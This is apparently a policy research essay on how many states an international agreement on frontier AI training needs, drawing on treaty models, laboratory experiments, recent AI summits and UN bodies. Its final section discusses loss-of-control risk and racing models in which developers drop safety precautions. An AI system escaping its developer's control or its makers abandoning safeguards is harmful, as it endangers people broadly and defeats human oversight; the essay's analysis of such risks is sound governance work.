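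Harstad also shows that a minimum participation rule favours depth. If a strict treaty takes effect only when all five states ratify it, each state gains 8 units with the treaty and nothing without it, so none has a reason to stay out. Those 8 units are more than twice the 3.5 each would get from pledge-and-review at 0.25. But the rule works only if the states would abandon the treaty when one of them refused, which is doubtful because the other four would still gain 4.5 units each by going ahead.

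A more serious objection is that negotiations in the model never fail. The parties always reach a deal, and with two members the strict deal is always available. Real governments may bargain for years and sign nothing. We can roughly allow for this by assuming that failure leaves the parties with no gain. With the same members under both procedures, pledge-and-review at *w* = 0.25 delivers about 44 per cent of the gain from a strict agreement, so it is the better choice if the strict negotiations have less than a 44 per cent chance of success. The break-even chance is 19 per cent at *w* = 0.1 and 2 per cent at *w* = 1/97. This gives an argument for self-set pledges between Washington and Beijing, but the argument depends on how hard it is to reach a stricter agreement and has nothing to do with breadth.

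Compliance is another reason to keep pledges modest. In Harstad's model, a party that breaks its pledge benefits from the others' contributions for one period, and then cooperation ends. A demanding commitment makes cheating more tempting, so the parties keep their promises without outside enforcement only if *w* is below a certain limit. That limit is the same for two members as for 195. It is lower if the others might fail to notice a breach, and a secret training run may be harder to notice than a coal plant. Where the limit is too low, Harstad notes, governments can make cheating less attractive, for example by making the commitments legally binding. The depth of an agreement between two frontier states is therefore likely to depend more on inspection and penalties than on recruiting members.

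### Where AI departs from the model

Harstad assumes that the parties have the same costs and the same benefits from one another's efforts, though they may start with different technology and energy needs. The parties in AI are much less alike, because the United States is well ahead of China in both computing capacity and models. A limit on training would require the United States to give up its lead and China to give up the chance of catching up, and the two governments may value these very differently. When parties differ this much, a strict agreement that seems easy for two identical states may not be possible unless one side compensates the other.

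The model also assumes that a unit of effort is worth the same whoever makes it and however much the others have done, which is a reasonable approximation for greenhouse gases. The assumption fails for AI if the main danger is that a single developer builds a dangerous system, because the restraint of all the others might then be worth very little. Including every relevant party would then be vital, but the number of other members would hardly matter.

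In the model, outsiders carry on with business as usual and enjoy the benefits of the agreement. An outsider to an AI agreement could gain more than that, because a developer that keeps training while its rivals hold back may take their customers, and a state that does so may gain a military advantage. Staying out would then be more attractive than in the model, and the stable coalition would be smaller than 1 + 2/*w*.

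Harstad finds that the best length for a commitment period is the same under both procedures, and he treats this as the reason Kyoto and Paris both settled on five years. Long periods let pledges go out of date as technology improves, while short ones discourage investment, because parties expect their new capacity to count against them in the next round of bargaining. Frontier AI also changes so much faster than energy systems that a pledge about particular models would be out of date long before five years had passed.

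### Does breadth have to cost depth?

Harstad cites Gilligan (2004) and Bernauer et al. (2013) as political scientists who have criticized the assumptions in the economic literature on breadth and depth. He replies that the trade-off between the two in his model follows from the difference between the bargaining procedures, and is not an assumption, because a procedure that makes parties consider one another more also makes membership more burdensome.

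That reply explains how a trade-off can arise, but it does not show that every treaty must face one. In the model, all members carry the same burden. A treaty can instead set different obligations for different members, as Kyoto did. An AI agreement could impose strict limits on training in the United States and China while requiring only reports or cooperation with inspectors from the other 180 or so states. Including those states would then reduce the agreement's depth very little.

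Kyoto also shows how such a division can go wrong, since its exemption for China helped keep the United States out. But China was itself a relevant party, because it was already a large emitter and its emissions were growing fast. Exempting a state that trains no frontier models would not give any developer a comparable advantage, unless developers could easily move their training there.

### What happened in the laboratory

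Economists have tested several versions of pledge-and-review in experiments where people play for money. The groups had two to five members, which is far too few to represent the Paris Agreement but suits the question here because it is close to the number of relevant states in AI.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, recruited 195 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of five. Each player had 20 poker chips, five worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given paid each player €0.05. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. The risk of this loss fell steadily above 50 chips and reached zero only if the players gave all 100.

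Once the group had passed 50 chips, each player's interest conflicted with the group's. Giving another €1 chip was worth €0.45 to the giver, through the small payment and the lower risk, but €2.25 to the five players together, so each player preferred that the others give.

The players first proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. They then made nonbinding individual pledges and contributed in two rounds. Some groups played only this game. In the others, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools, either before the contributions, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

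Review raised players' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Players who expected a review before or after the contributions proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the roughly 79 proposed without review. The largest increase in contributions was 19 per cent, when the review came at the end, and it was not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.112). It still reduced the average risk of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. When the review came earlier, its effect on contributions was too small to distinguish from chance.

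The differences between groups were much larger. Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, and six gave 50 or fewer. The six failed groups averaged 1.66 free riders, defined as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round, and the eleven successful groups averaged 0.09. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that one or two free riders almost guarantee a bad result, partly because cooperative players then cut their own contributions in the second round. Six failed groups are thin evidence, and some of the connection is arithmetic, since a free rider's small contribution is part of the group's total. But the cuts by cooperative players are a real effect, and a warning for any small agreement without penalties.

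Pledge-and-review did better in one experiment when the review had more power. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (2021), Lippert and Tremewan had participants at the University of Auckland play 20 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. Each player had 12 units of money per round, and each unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. In the basic game, contributions took effect at once. In the pledge-and-review versions, the players saw each other's pledges and voted, and the contributions went ahead only if both agreed. Otherwise, each player received a fallback payment, which in the simplest version was the original 12 units.

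Payoffs were about 10 per cent higher with the vote than without it, and the gain from cooperation more than doubled. Average contributions in the simplest version were 5.5 units, against 2.6 in the basic game. They also held steady over all 20 rounds, while in the basic game they declined, as is usual in such experiments. Lippert and Tremewan think the vote let cooperative players test a partner without risk, since they lost nothing by pledging generously if the partner pledged little and they voted no. The generous player also gave up little by refusing. If one player pledged all 12 units and the other only 6, a no vote lowered the generous player's payoff by 1.5 units and the other's by 7.5.

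One result counts against Harstad's explanation of *w*, which implies that pledge-and-review works because parties are uncertain about what the others will accept. When Lippert and Tremewan made the fallback payments uncertain, theory predicted that both players would pledge all 12 units. They pledged 6.2 on average, less than the 7.6 in the version without uncertainty. The threat of refusal seems to matter, but for a simpler reason than the one in the model.

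The vote in Auckland was considerably stronger than anything in the Paris Agreement, where no party can reject another's nationally determined contribution. It resembles a deal between two states in which either may walk away before the limits take effect. Such a deal is feasible for the United States and China but not for 194 parties, since requiring a unanimous vote would give each of them a veto.

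Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared pledges with other ways of negotiating. Their 500 participants, in Munich, played in groups of four. In the main experiment, the players had different amounts of money and different stakes in the common project. Some groups used individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement, with each player deciding only for themselves. Others negotiated a package that specified each member's contribution and took effect only if all of them agreed. The rest negotiated a uniform minimum, where each player proposed one figure for everybody and the lowest proposal became binding on all.

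| Average investment, as a share of the best possible | Individual commitments | Negotiated package | Uniform minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different players, commitments enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Different players, no enforcement | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Identical players, commitments enforced | 41% | 58% | 57% |

The uniform minimum did best because it protected players from exploitation. A player who raised its proposal could never end up bound to more than the others, and if its proposal was the lowest, raising it raised everyone's commitment. The negotiated packages were ambitious, at 87 per cent of the best level, but only 43 per cent of negotiations produced one. The players could not agree on who should contribute more. When they were identical, an equal split was the obvious answer, and packages did as well as the uniform minimum.

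The uniform minimum without enforcement also beat individual commitments with enforcement, by 52 per cent to 45. So in a small group, setting a uniform minimum mattered at least as much as enforcement.

In the same experiment, 82 per cent of players chose to join negotiations over a uniform minimum, almost the same as the 83 per cent who joined under individual commitments. A strict procedure should deter some parties, and for groups of four Harstad's formula would suggest a coalition of three under strict bargaining and all four under loose pledges. The comparison is rough, because costs in this game rise steadily rather than steeply, and students in a laboratory may be more willing to join than governments. But the experiment gives no sign that a small group has to accept shallow commitments to keep its members.

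### Are these groups more like AI or like Paris?

The groups in the experiments are clearly closer in size to the set of states that can train frontier AI than to the parties to a climate agreement. Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that the number of parties may affect how well each procedure works. They note that with 192 countries some will always be unwilling to support an ambitious policy, and a uniform minimum set by the least willing would then achieve nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg add that the incentive to free-ride generally grows with group size. Both concerns are reasons to give the results less weight for climate, but they are much weaker for an agreement among two to five states.

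A uniform commitment is also easier to imagine for AI than for emission cuts. The same limit on the computation used in any single training run could apply to every member, like the FLOP limits in the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence. With two members, though, the lowest-proposal rule would let the less cautious government set the limit. In the Munich game, theory predicts the best outcome only if at least three of the four players take part.

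The laboratory differs from both cases in other ways. All players saw what the others had contributed, while governments would have to find out through inspectors, chip records and intelligence. Players earned money but gained nothing from earning more than others in their group, whereas a lead in AI is valuable because others do not have it. A player could also carry out a pledge alone, but a government would have to make its developers comply.

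None of the experiments varied the number of players, either. They show how well different procedures work inside a small group, but they cannot confirm the threshold of 5 or 15 parties. The evidence for that threshold is still a model fitted to climate treaties. The model's firmest result for AI, which requires no estimate of *w*, is that two or three relevant parties that can reach a strict agreement gain nothing by loosening it to attract others.

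## What do states without frontier models add to an agreement?

In Harstad's model, each party contributes only by restraining itself, so a state with nothing to restrain would add nothing. Governments can also help in other ways. Taiwan trains no frontier models, but developers need its chips to train theirs, and any government can refuse a permit for a data centre. Some of these contributions need only a handful of states while others need nearly all of them, so how many states an AI agreement should include depends on which contributions it relies on.

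### Chips and chipmaking equipment

A government whose companies make chips, memory or lithography machines can attach conditions to its export licences. It could allow sales only to data centres that register their chips and that refuse to rent capacity to any developer that has broken a training limit. If a data centre's owner violated the terms, the supplier would stop selling replacements. According to *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, a country can also use export controls unilaterally to influence AI policy elsewhere.

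Controlling the supply of AI chips requires only Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Adding Peru or Latvia would change little unless smugglers began routing chips through them.

Universal membership rules could even exclude a government the agreement needs. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or a party to the Paris Agreement, because most governments do not recognize it as a state. An AI treaty with the same membership rules would leave out the government that regulates the chipmaker TSMC, so negotiators would need a separate arrangement with Taiwan.

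A coalition of suppliers is already forming outside the UN. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, describes the American-led "Pax Silica" as a group of countries that cooperate on supply-chain security and economic advantage, whether or not they share values. Its members have the assets needed to control chips, but they aim to secure the supply. They would probably find it much harder to withhold chips from an American developer that ignored a training limit than from a Chinese one.

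### Hosting developers who leave

If the United States limited training runs at home, a developer might move its next run to a data centre abroad. Other governments could stop this by refusing permits, power connections or chip imports. A single willing host country would be enough to defeat the limit, so this seems at first to be the best argument for including every state.

In practice, far fewer than 190 states could host a frontier run. Belfield expected a run to need five gigawatts by 2030, which over a year is about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly what New Zealand generates. The developer would also need millions of chips, and if suppliers refused to deliver them, the host government's position would hardly matter. The governments whose refusal to host a run would matter are therefore those that already have large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and others with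 power and money to spare.

The AI diffusion framework, a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, would have given the United States a substitute for the cooperation of states without frontier models. It would have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that President Trump had repealed the framework, which Kratsios believed put partners such as India in a second tier. He also offered American help with financing and building AI infrastructure abroad. If this help succeeds, more countries will be able to host large training runs, and a limit on training will depend on more governments.

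A home government can also forbid its companies to train models abroad, as it can forbid them to pay bribes abroad. Cooperation from host states matters most when the home government will not do this, or when a company gives up its nationality.

### Conditions on sale and use

A government could require a developer to prove that a model stayed within an agreed training limit, or to let outside experts test it, before selling it in that country. A developer that refused could still build the model but would lose customers there. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. He meant this as proof of American success, but it also suggests how much those companies could lose. User numbers are only a rough guide to that loss, since many users pay nothing and a few rich markets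 probably matter more than a hundred poor ones.

Unlike the refusal to host, this works by degrees. Each additional market that takes part gives a defector slightly more to lose, and the others still have an effect if one state stays out.

The European Union is the main test of whether a large market gives states influence over AI developed abroad. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in Europe, and supporters hoped for a "Brussels Effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European standards because the market is too large to ignore. Chatham House judges that this has not yet happened in AI, and that many governments that might have copied the EU have chosen lighter rules or closer ties with Washington or Beijing. Countries that depend on foreign models are reluctant to impose conditions because they fear losing access. However, most major AI companies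 have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers transparency, safety and security. Chatham House stresses that the code is not binding and that political pressure could weaken it, but the companies would have had little reason to sign if they had no European business to protect.

Conditions on sale do not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research or supplies only to its own country's military. They are also weak against open-weight models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar argument for international rules, that governments cannot easily contain access to many models within their borders.

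### Reporting incidents

An AI agent that runs on servers in California can damage a computer system in Australia. The developer may not notice, or may prefer not to publicize it, while the Australian government has access to the victims and records, and a reason to investigate. If Australia sent a report in a standard form to a shared registry, investigators in other countries could check whether the same model had failed in the same way there. A report might also reveal that a developer had a more capable model than it had declared. In 2023, Mulgan and others proposed a standardized global database of incidents as part of a "Global AI Observatory", according to *International AI Institutions*.

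Wide membership clearly helps with incident reporting. People use the same few models almost everywhere, so each additional state widens the area under observation, and a state can report without anyone else's consent. Reporting is also inexpensive, but its value is limited because it comes after the harm. Some governments will hide breaches of their own systems, and many lack specialists who can recognize when an AI agent caused one. Training and equipment for poorer countries would therefore improve safety as well as development.

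### Binding future entrants

A state with no frontier developer can accept a limit on training with almost no difficulty, since it has no company that would lobby against it. If one of its firms approaches the frontier later, the rule will already be in place. The most likely entrants are countries with capital, electricity and engineers, perhaps twenty of them. Including the rest would guard against a wrong guess about who will enter, or against a new training method that made frontier models much cheaper.

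A state that can't train frontier AI gives up nothing by promising not to, so the promise may be easy to drop once keeping it requires a sacrifice. The state can also leave the treaty, as the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement. Under pledge-and-review, a new frontier state could even remain a member and write itself a looser pledge. A common limit would hold new frontier states to their promises better than self-set pledges, particularly if a state that left also lost access to chips or models.

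### Legitimacy

An agreement is legitimate when the people it affects accept that its makers had the right to decide. Many people affected by frontier AI live in countries that don't build it. If their governments helped write the rules, they may be more willing to turn away a developer fleeing regulation elsewhere or to report an incident, so legitimacy could strengthen all the other contributions. Legitimacy requires nearly every state to have a place in the agreement.

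The United Nations has the strongest claim to legitimacy. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the UN has an advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits because all countries can take part on formally equal terms. He adds that the same inclusiveness makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. Legitimacy plausibly makes governments more willing to cooperate, but this is untested for AI because no universal body has yet asked a government to do anything about AI that it would rather not do.

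### What wide membership costs

Under a consensus rule, any party can block a decision, so every new member adds a possible veto. If each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given text, five states would all accept it about 95 per cent of the time, but 194 states would all accept it only about 14 per cent of the time. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so the true odds would be better, but adding members would still lower them.

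Pledge-and-review avoids part of the veto problem because each state can make its pledge without the others' approval, though the parties still need consensus on common rules for reporting and review. Majority voting would remove the veto, but outvoted states may then stay out of the agreement, which defeats its purpose if they are the frontier states.

Negotiators usually avoid a veto by weakening the text until the least willing party can accept it. Chatham House reports that critics said negotiators weakened the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, in this way, and warns that the same could happen in talks on AI.

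Wide agreements also take time. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states, adopted its convention on AI in May 2024, and the convention was still not in force 29 months later. The UN General Assembly created its Global Dialogue on AI in August 2025, and governments are to begin working towards common understandings at the second meeting in May 2027. That interval of 20 months is about three times the estimated Chinese lag.

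The last drawback is that many pledges would come from states with nothing to restrain. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 has 90 countries behind it. Only nine of them train frontier models, supply the critical hardware or belong to the data-centre hosts named earlier: the United States, China, South Korea, the Netherlands, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Counting France, which has Mistral, would make ten. Taiwan and Malaysia are not among the 90. The number of countries behind an agreement therefore reveals very little about whether it could affect training, and reviewing 80 empty pledges would take time that reviewers could spend on the other ten.

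### The record since 2021

| Text or body | Who joined | United States | China | Did it oblige anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, November 2021 | 193 states | Had not adopted it by 2024 | Joined | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joined | Joined | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Joined | Did not join | No |
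| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | 20 countries and the EU signed; only the EU ratified | Signed, did not ratify | Did not sign | Only once it enters into force |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | Refused | Joined | No |
| UN scientific panel, vote of February 2026 | 117 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Voted against | Voted in favour | No, it only assesses evidence |
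| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries and 2 organizations | Joined | Joined | No |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Delegations from 163 countries | Objects to the forum | Supports UN work on AI | No |

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious harm and agreed to commission a report on the state of the science. China attended the Seoul summit six months later but did not sign the ministerial statement. Developers also signed their own promises in Seoul, which are separate from the governments' statement.

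The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit. Kratsios says Vice President Vance used the summit to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A stronger text might have won over the British but would probably have pushed the Americans further away.

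Both frontier states endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Newspapers first reported 88 endorsers, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among those that joined later, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The official version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mentions training only for workers and officials. It includes shared tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, but nothing on exports, hosting or conditions of sale. Many had hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Those states could have used the summit to promise one another some of the measures described above, but they did not.

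The US refused a text with about 60 signatories and accepted one with 92 a year later, so the number of members can hardly explain its choice. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement noteworthy, given the administration's criticism of multilateral organizations and its withdrawal from several. The US most likely accepted the text because it imposed no obligations. Bletchley is evidence against blaming large membership for the weak texts, because its 28 governments accepted no obligations either. The frontier states' reluctance seems to have mattered more than the size of the group.

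The Council of Europe convention is the exception, because its parties will have legal duties. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Four more are needed, and at least three must come from Council members because the EU is not one. The EU's ratification also covers its 27 member states, so the treaty is somewhat broader than the list of ratifications shows.

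Even in force, the convention would do little to restrain frontier training. It lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which train nearly all frontier models. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The convention also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for use. It serves a different, worthwhile purpose, which is to protect human rights where people use AI. Although the convention is binding, China has not joined it, and no individual state has ratified it yet.

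The United Nations has gone furthest towards including every country. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed areas of emerging agreement rather than commitments, including that unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries can develop and govern AI.

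The scientific panel has 40 experts, who will assess published research on AI every year. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the United States demanded a recorded vote on their appointment and, with Paraguay, voted against it, while its European and Asian allies voted in favor with China and Russia. The lopsided result had no effect on the country with the most frontier developers. The panel can still be useful to governments without their own experts, but that will depend on its independence, and Ukraine has already objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions.

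### Who should have a say?

The United Nations bases its case for the Dialogue on fairness. Countries with advanced AI sectors have written most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least influence, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), which carries the UN's announcement. Uruguay made the same argument in the General Assembly on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. If Washington and Beijing negotiated alone, they might accept risks that fall mainly on others, or write rules that keep everyone else dependent on their companies. People in Nigeria would suffer some of the harm from a serious accident without having had a chance to object.

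The United States replies that AI governance must be local. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi, arguing that international efforts are either symbolic or sacrifice national self-determination. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the American delegate told the General Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were an overreach, and objected to attempts to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This position reflects a reasonable concern that, if each state had one vote, 191 governments could impose limits on two, which would bear nearly all the direct burden.

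China supports the universal forums, but so far this has not required it to give anything up. It asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and Chatham House thinks Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Both frontier states would probably refuse to let a majority of the General Assembly decide how their companies train models.

The American argument is much weaker against giving other states a voice without a vote. A country that learns about incidents, sees inspection results and can comment on the rules does not control anyone's industry. Self-determination also applies to those states, since a government that sets conditions on the models sold in its territory is exercising its own sovereignty.

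Giving these countries a greater say might not lead to more restraint. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Kratsios appeals to the same priority when he warns that a focus on speculative risks keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. If every government had equal weight in a forum, the agenda would probably turn towards access to chips, data and worker training. Limits on frontier models could then become part of a bargain in which poorer countries cooperated in return for access.

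Some states are in a strong position to demand a say in return for their cooperation. A deal between Washington and Beijing would be easier to evade if the Netherlands did not police its exports or if Malaysia rented its data centres to anyone who paid. Perhaps two dozen governments have something of this kind to offer. The other 170 or so have much less to bargain with, since they can offer incident reports and smaller markets, and their claim to a say rests mostly on the harm an accident could do to them.

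## Can one defecting developer undo everyone else's restraint?

Even if nearly every state accepted a limit on frontier training, one developer could still ignore it. A developer defects when it continues without restraint while others hold back, whether or not it ever made a pledge. How much the others' restraint still helps depends on how developers' actions combine into harm. Some dangers grow a little with each careless developer, while others require only one.

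### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, which describes emission cuts well. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, as when the sea floods in over the lowest section of a wall. Under the *best-shot* rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

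The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* His table of types, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, adds *mutual restraint*, where countries provide the good by not doing something, and *coordination*, where they need only do the same thing, such as adopt one standard for oil tankers. The table below leaves out coordination because a country that ignores a common standard mostly inconveniences itself. The two columns on AI are a judgement.

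| Type | What the result depends on | Barrett's example | Counterpart in AI | Effect of one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | The total of all contributions | Slowing climate change | Avoiding separate accidents at separate developers | Loses its own share |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | Keeping a dangerous capability from criminals | May undo everything |
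| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a better safety method | Changes little |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone holding back | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to build a system that nobody can control | Depends on how the others respond |

Misuse is the risk closest to a weakest-link problem. A criminal who wants help attacking a power grid needs only one capable model without safeguards, so refusals by four developers protect nobody if a fifth agrees. Open-weight models make this worse because developers can't recall them. But the comparison is imperfect because a weaker model gives less help and some criminals will not find the one without safeguards.

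Whether one defector can undo the others' restraint is harder to judge for loss of control, in which a developer can no longer stop or correct its own system. If such failures come from mistakes particular to each developer, every careful developer removes one source of danger. If they come from a flaw in the training methods that everyone uses, the first developer to push them far enough will run into it, however careful the others are.

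Competitive pressure is a mutual restraint problem. A developer that shortens its safety testing may do little damage directly, but its rivals may shorten theirs to avoid losing customers.

AI Impacts classified some of the problems similarly, though it assumed that governments would lead development. It treated the technical work of controlling advanced AI as a single-best-effort problem, and not seizing the benefits for one country as a mutual-restraint problem.

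Hirshleifer's main result is fairly encouraging. Free-riding is less of a problem for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on total contributions, and more of a problem for best-shot goods. Anyone who shirks under the weakest-link rule receives less of the good, whereas under the best-shot rule they can leave the work to someone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, strongly confirmed this. But the result depends on every participant wanting the good and gaining nothing else by shirking, whereas an AI developer that drops its safeguards may win customers.

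A weak link may also be unable to do its part. Everyone gained from the eradication of smallpox, whose last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett doubts that the campaign would succeed today, because eradication needed every country's active cooperation and Somalia's government fell in 1991.

### An illustration with five developers

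The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe if they work without restraint and a 0.2 per cent chance if they hold back, and that these chances are independent.

Without restraint, each of the five developers has a 0.98 probability of getting through the year safely. The probability that all five do is 0.98⁵, or 0.904, so the total risk is 9.6 per cent. Restraint raises each developer's probability to 0.998, which lowers the total risk to 1.0 per cent if all five hold back. If one does not, the probability of a safe year is 0.98 × 0.998⁴, or 0.972, and the total risk is 2.8 per cent. That is nearly three times the risk under full restraint, but the other four developers still achieve about four fifths of the reduction.

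| Situation | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Share of the reduction that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 9.6% | None |
| All five hold back | 1.0% | All |
| One defects, independent risks | 2.8% | About four fifths |
| One defects, any one unrestrained developer suffices | 9.6% | None |
| One defects and the others follow | 9.6% | None |

In the fourth row, all the developers face the same danger instead of five separate ones. Suppose there is a 9.6 per cent chance that current training methods produce an uncontrollable system at the next level of capability. If they do, any developer who reaches that level without precautions will produce one, so the risk is 9.6 per cent whether one developer does so or five.

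The last row has the same total for a different reason. The risks are independent again, but the other four developers respond to the defector by giving up their own restraint. An agreement can help in this case because its members can decide in advance how to respond if somebody defects.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If independent risks and a single shared danger were equally likely, the expected risk with one defector would be 6.2 per cent, and about two fifths of the reduction would remain. The result is the same if the risks are certain to be independent but there is an even chance that the others follow the defector.

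The defector also does more damage the longer it continues. If the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be 64 per cent if nobody held back, 25 per cent if one developer defected and 9.5 per cent if all five held back.

### How much time does a pause buy?

Restraint can also be valuable because it delays a dangerous capability while researchers and governments prepare for it. One defector limits this delay to its own lag behind the leading developers, if they stop and it continues at the pace they had kept.

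Suppose the follower is four months behind, which is within Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, and the leaders pause when they are six months away from some new capability. The follower catches up with the paused models in month four and reaches the new capability in month ten. The pause delays that capability by four months, and a longer pause would not delay it further.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier and asked for an "extra year or two". A four-month lag would provide between a sixth and a third of that time. Even the six-and-a-half-month lag that 80,000 Hours estimated for Chinese developers would provide only about a quarter to a half.

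The delay grows if the follower depends on the leaders, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy. If it takes four months to catch up, as before, and then advances at two thirds of the leaders' former pace, it needs nine months to make the next six months' worth of progress. A capability the leaders would have reached in six months then arrives in month 13, seven months late, and one that was a year away arrives ten months late. Longer delays would probably require the follower to run short of chips as well.

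The defector could also shorten the delay by attracting investors, engineers and customers from the paused developers. Once it passes the leaders, the most capable developer is also the one least willing to hold back. If the leaders have used the delay to develop safety methods, they can publish them for everyone, but the defector may not use them.

### Would the others keep holding back?

Much of the answer depends on how developers respond to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level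 of safety and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *μ* = 2. At this value, capability can add up to 2 points to a score, while dropping all precautions adds 1.

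| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, except that adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, so if capability affects who wins much more than corner-cutting does, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

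The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If all capabilities are public, the leading team drops its precautions just far enough that the second team has no reason to compete. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it takes 30 per cent of the possible precautions and has a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take every precaution.

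Only the winner's safety counts in this model, so a careless team that can't win does harm only if it is close enough behind to make the leader careless too.

The model is an imperfect guide to AI developers because it assumes that all teams choose their safety level once, without seeing what the others do, and that the winner alone determines the outcome. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety just to make their systems work in the real world. This is a fair point about ordinary reliability, but it is less reassuring about rare failures, since a product can have them and still sell well.

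*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that respond to each other. Each chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety measures can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood never falls as the gap between capability and safety grows.

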